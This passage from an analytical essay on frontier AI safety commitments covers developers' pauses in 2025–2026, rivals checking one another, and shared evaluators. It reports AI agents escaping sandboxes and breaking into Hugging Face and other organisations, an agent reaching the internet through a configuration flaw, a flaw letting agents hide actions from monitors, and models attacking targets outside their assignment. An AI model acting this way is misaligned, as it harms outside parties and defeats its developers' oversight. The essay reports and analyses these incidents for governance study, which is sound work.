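The same discovery could also lead to different procedures at real companies. OpenAI has a Critical threshold for cyber capability, and Google DeepMind requires a safety case at its own critical level. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, as Williams and Freund point out, though its legal compliance framework has two levels for cyberattacks. Outsiders checking whether all three companies had kept the Seoul pledge would have to compare three different tests.

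### Whether a halt may depend on rivals

Several signatories now let their competitors' behaviour affect their own safeguards or their decisions to pause. People can reasonably disagree about whether this fits the pledge.

Under the pledge, a company arguably can't justify deploying a risky model by pointing to its rivals' models. The signatories promised to keep the risks of their own models below thresholds, and made no exception for companies with careless rivals. If a model could help to kill thousands of people, that risk does not become tolerable because another company sells a similar model. A promise not to deploy a model "at all" would also mean very little if it lapsed whenever a rival released one, since competition is the main reason a company would be tempted to break it.

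A company could reply that the text lets it define thresholds using deployment contexts and "other relevant risk factors". One such factor might be whether attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. On this reading, a model's risk is the risk it adds, which could be small if an equally capable model is already available. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches to all eight paragraphs, including the one with the promise to halt. Anthropic publicly explained its reasons when it changed its policy, as the text requires.

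The reply is most convincing for a narrow clause like OpenAI's, which rules out any meaningful rise in overall risk. It is much less convincing for a company that believes the total risk is intolerable but continues because its rivals do, which Anthropic's current policy allows for. The company might argue that its own model added little to the total risk, but it would then be relying on a comparison with its rivals rather than the absolute limit that many people thought it had accepted.

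The argument from changing approaches would also reduce the pledge to a promise to be open about plans, because a signatory could remove the commitment to halt as long as it explained why. It makes more sense to read the provision as letting a company change how it measures and reduces risk while keeping that commitment. The drafters didn't make this clear, though, so a company that takes the looser view has some support in the text.

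The choice between these readings matters most when several companies lose their safety arguments together. On the strict reading, A, B and C must each stop if they can't control the risk. On the looser one, each can cite the other two as a reason to continue. The first company to release a dangerous model can't say that similar models are already on the market, but if it expects its rivals to release theirs within weeks, it may argue that waiting would achieve little.

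### What happened after Seoul

The governments at Seoul also wanted to work out shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a plan to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society before the next summit, in Paris. Shared thresholds would have removed some of the differences between A, B and C. But the governments' joint statement at Paris in February 2025 only noted the earlier voluntary commitments, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

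The Paris summit was also the deadline for companies to publish their safety frameworks. By December 2025, 12 had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts the other eight signatories as having broken their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only six of those eight as not having published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are IBM and Samsung. METR treats IBM separately because the company has summarised its existing AI governance.

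The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework, so nobody outside those companies can tell what would make them stop.

Lawmakers have since built on parts of the pledge. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies agree to set measurable thresholds and allow a margin of safety, which is more than they promised in Seoul. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed only its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

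California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and can fine them if they don't. This gives a company's written promise to halt some legal force, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The requirement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that deletes its promise to halt can no longer violate it.

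## What developers did when several crossed a threshold together

Written promises are weak evidence of what a company will do when stopping costs it money, but events in 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence. Within months of one another, several developers found that they could no longer call their models too weak to help with biological weapons, and later with serious cyberattacks. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work.

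About half of those stops followed incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments or into other organisations' systems, so the stops can't all be counted as responses to a lost inability argument. A company has reason to stop after such an incident whether or not its models have reached a threshold, and rivals that had no incident may see no reason to stop too.

### Biological and chemical weapons in 2025

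Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, with stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. These included classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones) and tighter security around the model's weights, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive access. Anthropic did not claim that this security would stop a determined state attacker.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company published its plans in June 2025, when its models were approaching its High threshold for biology but it had not yet declared any model dangerous. It promised stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. In July it applied the protections for High capability to ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a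 novice cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning level for these weapons, which the company sets below the threshold itself. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and for about six weeks outsiders had no official account of the model's protections. In August, xAI published a model card describing filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

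The protections differed enough for customers to notice. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. Amodei also said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If he is right, Anthropic kept its safeguards despite the commercial pressure that pessimists expect. But he was defending his company's record, so he had reason to pick examples that flattered it.

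On this evidence, standards rose in 2025, but unevenly. The unevenness limits how much the public gained, because a would-be attacker blocked by one company's filters can try another company's model.

The 2025 episode was also a fairly easy test. A filter on a narrow set of questions annoys some biologists and uses a little computing power, and all four companies could keep releasing models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the company's pause in summer 2026 as its first in response to safety concerns, so OpenAI did not stop development over biology in 2025. The episode therefore gives some support to the view that developers don't need a joint halt when protections impose little burden, but it can't show what they would do if protections were a heavy burden or months away.

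### Cyberattacks in 2026

Developers faced harder choices over cyber capability. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models that same month, but until June it let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them.

The contrast doesn't prove that Anthropic was more careful, because Mythos Preview was far better at long attacks than earlier models and so gave Anthropic more reason to worry. The table compares the main models and shows how soon others caught up.

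| Model | What its developer did | How soon others had something comparable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Released it in February with safeguards for High capability | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month; an open-weight model matched both on short tasks about four months later |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited it to selected partners; released Mythos-class models generally in June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished one of AISI's simulated attacks within weeks |
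| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks in August | It was itself catching up: in October Anthropic said it nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed parts of development and release in August; limited its advanced cyber functions in September | Hard to tell, since rivals use different thresholds |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave its cyber-defence partners access, so defenders had roughly two months with the model before general release. By October, eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, anyone could download a model that nearly matched them. Holding Mythos back for a full year would therefore have added little protection against attackers who were willing to wait.

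Anthropic limited access to Mythos, but an unauthorised group got access on the day the company announced it, according to Tech Trenches, a blog whose writer is sceptical of Anthropic.

The end of the restriction in June has two plausible explanations. Amodei says stronger cyber safeguards were ready by then. A pessimist could reply that OpenAI had a comparable model by April, so by waiting, Anthropic was losing customers and protecting the public less and less. Both could be true, and the dates alone aren't enough to determine which is right, though Anthropic did wait roughly two months after GPT-5.5 appeared.

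OpenAI's response to Astra is the clearest case of a developer acting on a threshold. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay. According to Axios, this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Mythos, but that limited who could use a finished model and did not slow its development.

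OpenAI then gathered better evidence. It worried that a public test might have leaked into Astra's training data, so it built another from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI declared the threshold met on 1 September and began the release two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

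OpenAI's safeguards had improved in that time, at least by its own measurements. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the filters that OpenAI runs on top of the model. The company expected the safeguards to block some legitimate security work at first. It did not argue that a rival's weaker safeguards justified the release, though its marginal-risk clause might have allowed that argument if the facts supported it.

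There is more doubt about whether Astra stays within its instructions. OpenAI put both models in a simulation of the task that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting targets outside the assignment. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But in AISI's simulated exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment far more often than Sol did. The tests differ, so neither result disproves the other, but AISI's result makes Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test less reassuring.

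In 2026, two leading developers slowed themselves down without a joint agreement, one for four months and the other for about four weeks. This is evidence against the claim that close rivals will always rush to release, but it is only weak evidence that they would show restraint together, because the two acted at different times and on different models. OpenAI was also applying a threshold that not every rival shared, since Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.

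### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, with the usual safety restrictions switched off. The agents used a software flaw to get out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which reported the attack to the police. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants OpenAI's nonprofit parent to keep firm control of safety decisions, says the attack involved over 17,000 actions in one weekend.

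OpenAI had not placed any model at its Critical threshold when this happened, and it says Astra was not involved. A rule requiring developers to pause only at that threshold would therefore not have stopped the test. The incident came from a capable system in a badly secured environment, and better security could have prevented it without delaying the model's training.

The break-in still matters to the inability argument, because after July OpenAI could hardly have claimed that its agents were unable to break into a real company. It was both a security failure and evidence of capability, and some of the measures that followed addressed both concerns.

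OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to two separate developments, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The company's public explanations were not quite consistent. Fortune reported that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were not directly a reaction to Hugging Face specifically. At the same briefing, OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, said that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*.

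The individual measures are easier to link to a specific cause than the general statements are. In its September account, OpenAI says it stopped certain training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its research systems. The possible threshold crossing led to the pause on Astra work that began on 7 August. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold for longer while it set stricter standards for future models, so the incident and the possible crossing probably both contributed to that delay.

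### The pauses from July to December 2026

The table lists the main stops. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which the model tries tasks and gets a score.

| Company and dates | What it stopped | Stated reason | End | Rivals' releases around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | Gradual, after a review of each workload | Moonshot's Kimi K3, 16 July |
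| OpenAI, two weeks before 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Stronger research security and monitoring | After two weeks, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August | New models from Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, 5 to 13 August |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyber capability | As each workload met the standard | As above |
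| Anthropic, several weeks up to late August | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Better security and alignment | After several weeks | As above |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | Security tests, repairs and a ban on internet access in training | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
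| OpenAI, late September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No release in October | Four Gemini 4 models, mid-October to 18 November; Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security for model weights and better alignment | Planned for January, with a possible extension | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November |
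| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of some frontier models | Misuse detection not good enough | When detection improves | None listed |

Under its summer restrictions, OpenAI paused its largest training run but continued smaller runs and evaluations, partly to find out whether the new safeguards worked. On 1 September, after the large run had restarted, the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

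Some of the extra safety work continued after the pause. OpenAI had previously monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, and had left out some runs in which models used tools. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A rival that skipped it could run more experiments on the same chips, so developers still have a reason to skip it after training restarts.

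On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A month later it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. As at OpenAI, the measures were a response to how the company ran its tests and training, and Anthropic could still develop and sell other models.

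### The September halt and the shelved model

OpenAI's next incident came on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had cut many of its models' possible routes to the internet after July but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service it had kept.

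OpenAI's halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort. OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards, a stricter rule than it had before July.

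OpenAI chose both the test and the standard for passing it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two reviewers had not checked the fixes.

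OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October. During those three weeks, a rival relying on public statements could have believed that OpenAI was still stopped. Nobody had promised to wait for OpenAI, so no agreement broke down, but a joint pause would need developers to disclose restarts much sooner.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. This looks more like a failed safety argument than the September halt does, although the argument was about the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. OpenAI had already stopped relying on the inability argument for Astra in cyber, and the tests cast doubt on one of the alternatives.

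While OpenAI held back, its rivals released new models. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's caution therefore put it at a competitive disadvantage, but Google and Anthropic didn't necessarily lower their standards, since either might have had adequate safeguards for the models it released.

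### Anthropic's delay and its withheld models

Anthropic delayed its next generation of models for six weeks because it decided they would require better alignment and security than the company had at the time, according to a passage by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He says neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. This is the only stop in the table in which a company held back a model before creating it, as the Seoul signatories promised to do if they couldn't keep the risk acceptable.

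Besides delaying training, Anthropic committed substantial staff time to safety and security. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had already moved dozens of people from training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was raising the number to well over 100. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued.

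Six weeks is about twice Anthropic's August lead over OpenAI, and a company that delays that long may now lose more progress than it used to. Tech Trenches recounts that METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times). At double speed, a company loses as much progress in a six-week delay as it did in twelve weeks before. It loses that much only if it would otherwise have used the time fully, and it can put some of the same staff and computing power into improving existing models.

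A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised that possibility, suggesting that Anthropic might have reached a natural break between one round of pretraining and the next. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had disclosed the delay before Amodei announced it on 30 November. The company's 26 October filing for its stock market flotation told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month", and listed the delay among the risks to the business. The Tech Trenches writer dislikes the publicity but accepts that the delay was real, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

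Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, according to the same blog. The rise is poor evidence that investors thought the delay harmless because, as the writer acknowledges, index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Investors could also have read about the delay a month earlier.

Anthropic's hold on some releases is more relevant to lost inability arguments than its training delay is. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says the company withheld the models because its safeguards were too weak to prevent possible misuse. This implies that it could not defend the models as harmless either. A developer should withhold a model, as Anthropic did, when it has neither an inability argument nor a safeguards argument.

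TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports that Amodei admitted to "costly delays" from holding back internal and commercial launches. It also reports that Anthropic had kept releasing updates to Mythos and Fable in recent months. Either the hold began after the releases of 9 November or it never covered those models. So the company gave up some sales but kept earning money from its main products. The hold was real but much less demanding than a general halt.

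### Whether any pause was coordinated

None of these stops was coordinated. The closest case was in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic both had some training on hold, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own agents and decided separately what to pause and when to restart. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind released new models that month.

September is a clearer test of whether the leading companies were acting together, because OpenAI announced its halt while it was still under way, and Amodei had asked the industry to pace itself only eight days before the halt began. Altman and Hassabis had both broadly agreed with him. Yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped training. Anthropic may not have known about the halt in time, since OpenAI announced it several days after it began, and Amodei's proposal never asked companies to stop whenever a rival did. Still, if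 the companies had been acting together, that week would have been the obvious time to show it.

The companies' announcements on 30 November looked more coordinated than their actions were. OpenAI published its call for limits a few hours after Amodei's essay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier, while Anthropic's delay had just begun. OpenAI also said it had been making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, which suggests it had not agreed on a pause with them.

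Companies can influence one another without an agreement, and there are some signs that they did. OpenAI described its August pause as "pacing model development", three weeks after employees of rival companies used the word "pacing" as the title of a public letter. Anthropic may also have decided on its delay while OpenAI still seemed to be stopped, since it disclosed the delay on 26 October, three days after the public learned that OpenAI had resumed training. A company that delays loses less ground if its nearest rival has recently lost time as well.

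RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, made a similar point, saying that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by around the same amount that autumn. OpenAI's two general stops add up to 25 days, against Anthropic's planned 42, but its largest run was held up for longer, and shelving a release can set a company back by months. If OpenAI's delays did affect Anthropic's decision, that would support part of the hopeful view, that a company stops more readily when it expects to lose less ground. This wouldn't require an agreement, but it would require a rival that had already slowed down, and Google gave no sign of doing so. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and it released its four Gemini 4 models over the following two months.

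## Whether rivals can trust and check one another

OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. In a stag hunt, that uncertainty can be enough to keep a race going, and it is hard to reduce because AI companies do most of the relevant work in private.

### What a rival would need to see

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to stop training above some level, and Google wanted to check on them before joining. Google would need to know which training runs they had under way, which is hard to tell from their releases. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 and still had not released them when METR published its findings on 5 November.

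Google would also need to know how the two companies used their existing models. A company that stops training can still use its best model to look for better training methods, then restart with an advantage. The safeguards on internal work matter too, since the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test.

Rivals also have to judge each other's decisions to resume training. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and told the public three weeks later. Unless a rival sees the evidence behind a restart, it can't tell whether the company has solved its problem or just lost patience.

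Companies do volunteer some information about their precautions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to put engineers on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. That would be a significant sacrifice, but rivals have only his word that it happened.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's main answer is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. In his September essay, he gives them three jobs: to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

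Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators, though Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's agreements so far fall short of that.

The most detailed findings so far come from METR, which spent months inside Anthropic. It interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, along with test results for unreleased models. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the project began well before the company committed to embedded evaluators and is separate from that commitment (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

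METR estimates that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. The estimate draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from using AI in research. Outsiders could hardly have established the speed-up themselves. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

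The terms of access limited what everyone else could learn. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, according to the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

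McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown others how to go faster. I think most rivals would say the same about their own data. The best evidence of how fast a company is moving is also the best guide to catching up with it. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by reading the evidence and sharing only its conclusion, though the rival must then trust the evaluator instead of the company.

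An evaluator also can't make the company act. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. METR's access made the question hard to avoid, but Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

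### Published reports and whistleblowers

A published risk report costs less than an evaluator, and rivals can later hold the company to its claims. But each company chooses what to include. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam writes that he could use little data from Anthropic in his critique of AI forecasts because it had not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic let METR see a great deal but published little of it. So rivals have learned more from OpenAI about how its models perform in daily work, and more from Anthropic about how quickly its research has sped up.

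Rivals may not be able to tell whether a developer that reports no safety testing did any. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card did not mention any safety testing before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says that skipping such tests would be extremely irresponsible, but that the company may have run them and not published the results.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company doesn't disclose. They are most useful for exposing a flagrant breach, such as a secret training run, because a large run needs many people and some of them would know about the agreement. They are less useful when a company has made a doubtful judgment about whether its safeguards are adequate, since its staff may disagree about that. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but the authorities needn't tell a rival.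 If nobody comes forward, it may mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to report a problem.

Better security can also reduce the number of potential witnesses to what a developer does. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The restrictions protect the weights from theft, but they also let fewer employees see what happens on the clusters.

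Leaks can at least show that a company's public position is incomplete. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The draft, which became public in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. About six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for much broader powers to block models. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been what Anthropic thought Congress would pass.

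### Watching the chips

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggests an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and says that tracking computing power and energy use could help make it workable. Large data centres are hard to hide, and an inspector can count chips without reading anyone's research.

An inspector could therefore confirm that a cluster had been switched off. But companies that pause training keep their clusters running to serve customers and run safety experiments, often on hardware that could also train a model. A power meter gives the same reading for all of these uses. To tell them apart, the inspector would need confidential records of what each job was doing.

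A more basic weakness of monitoring chips is that it can miss faster progress. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an inspector who watched only the chips would have noticed nothing unusual while progress roughly doubled. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei now prefers limits based on capability, with thresholds set by a qualified agency, to caps on computing power. The companies would then need to agree on how to measure capability.

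### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI's candidate is perplexity. To calculate it, a tester takes text that the model has not seen and notes, for each token, what probability the model had given to the token that actually came next. Here are two imaginary models on a three-token text:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 40% | 30% | 0.94 | 2.6 |
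| Model B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.71 | 2.0 |

The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct token. For model A that is (0.69 + 0.92 + 1.20) ÷ 3, or 0.94. Its perplexity is e^0.94, or about 2.6, so its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.6 equally likely tokens. Model B is better because its perplexity is only 2.

Pachocki argues for using perplexity because new abilities, in his view, come mainly from better prediction. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and abilities he calls transformative appeared below 0.8. Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve, whereas perplexity has stayed informative for years. It works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

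He admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. That is a weakness if the aim is to forbid a particular danger. It matters less for developers whose danger tests are no longer informative, because a limit on perplexity would make them stop and investigate before they knew which dangers to look for.

OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledges that companies are hard to compare. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal codebase, which most rivals don't have and so can't use to test their own models.

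They also split text into tokens differently, and this alone can change the score. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and each model's −ln(p) values add up to 9. If one model's software splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other's splits it into 12, the first model scores 0.90 and the second scores 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is about as large as the one between GPT-4 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

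Microsoft could make a direct comparison because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test text. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (thezvi). He suggests that other companies might report bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Companies that use different tokens could then compare scores, but they would still need to agree on a text.

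Perplexity also doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity scores, so a limit based on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

A limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. A developer could train on less code, do poorly on a test made of code, and still have a model that is dangerous in biology. So I'd put more weight on scores an outsider measured on several kinds of text.

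The measure may be most useful at first for tracking one company over time. Thezvi argues that it doesn't matter much yet if scores from different developers aren't comparable, because a sudden fall within one family of models is still informative. He has asked Anthropic to publish its scores, though he thinks securities law may have made that difficult until at least 14 December, when the quiet period after its IPO was due to end.

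### Anthropic's training delay as a test

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows how little a rival can confirm. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside the company would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, can't see the security work, and won't see when training starts.

The best evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, which also disclosed a delay. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so a rival can be fairly confident that Anthropic moved a date.

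It should be much less confident that Anthropic lost six weeks of progress, since the training run might not have been ready in November anyway. The stated purpose in the prospectus was to protect the weights from theft, and Amodei later added better alignment. Both may be true, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much work went into either. In January, Anthropic will also decide for itself whether the improvements are good enough.

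Its 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one is even harder to check. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the model.

An embedded evaluator could answer most of these questions from ordinary records: a training plan dated before the delay, logs of what ran on the clusters, and a list of completed security work. The evaluator wouldn't have to publish them. A prospectus is a poor substitute, because a company files one only when it sells shares and has to disclose only what matters to investors.

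### Developers outside any agreement

Even if the participants could check one another perfectly, they would learn nothing about companies that never joined. Those companies can catch up during a pause, and they give the participants the same excuse that a marginal-risk clause does. Transformer raises the concern that DeepSeek's apparent neglect of safety testing strengthens that excuse for American companies.

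The leaders can pause for no longer than a follower's lag if they want to stay ahead. Suppose they want to keep a three-month lead to allow for errors in the estimated lag and for the time it takes to restart. With Epoch's average Chinese lag of seven months, they could pause for four months. At the short end of Epoch's range, four months, they could pause for only one month, which is less than Anthropic's delay. At the long end, 14 months, they could pause for 11.

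This assumes that the followers advance at the leaders' old pace. They might slow down if they had been training on the leaders' outputs, a practice called distillation, and the leaders stopped releasing new models. But if AI doubled the speed of their research, as METR thinks it roughly has at Anthropic, they would close a four-month gap in two months. Measuring the lag by public releases can also overstate it, since Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

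Amodei wants to lengthen the lag by limiting chip exports and China's remote access to data centres, and by improving protection against theft and distillation. These measures would leave more time for a pause. But they might also make China less willing to negotiate one, and a pause longer than the lag requires Chinese developers to slow down too.

The two governments have at least agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and a further exchange was due by November. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped swarm of agents for an attack by the other, but neither side would learn from it what the other was training.

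A mutual limit would need much more intrusive checks. Neither government is likely to give the other's evaluators employee-like access to its leading laboratories. Counting chips seems more feasible, because inspectors could do it without seeing a model's design. But at Anthropic, it would have missed the acceleration that Amodei most wants to slow.

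## When several developers rely on the same evaluators

An outside evaluator can check things inside a company that the company's rivals can't. But there are few such evaluators, and competing developers use the same ones. If one evaluator makes a mistake, or if several use the same flawed test, the developers may all be wrong about their models in the same way.

### Who tests whom

Developers usually name their outside testers in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In April 2026, OpenAI listed cyber evaluations of GPT-5.5 by AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular, and a sandbagging evaluation by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names AISI, Irregular and Apollo again, and adds SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and Gray Swan, a company that tests how well models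 resist manipulation. Anthropic used AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Outside tester | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
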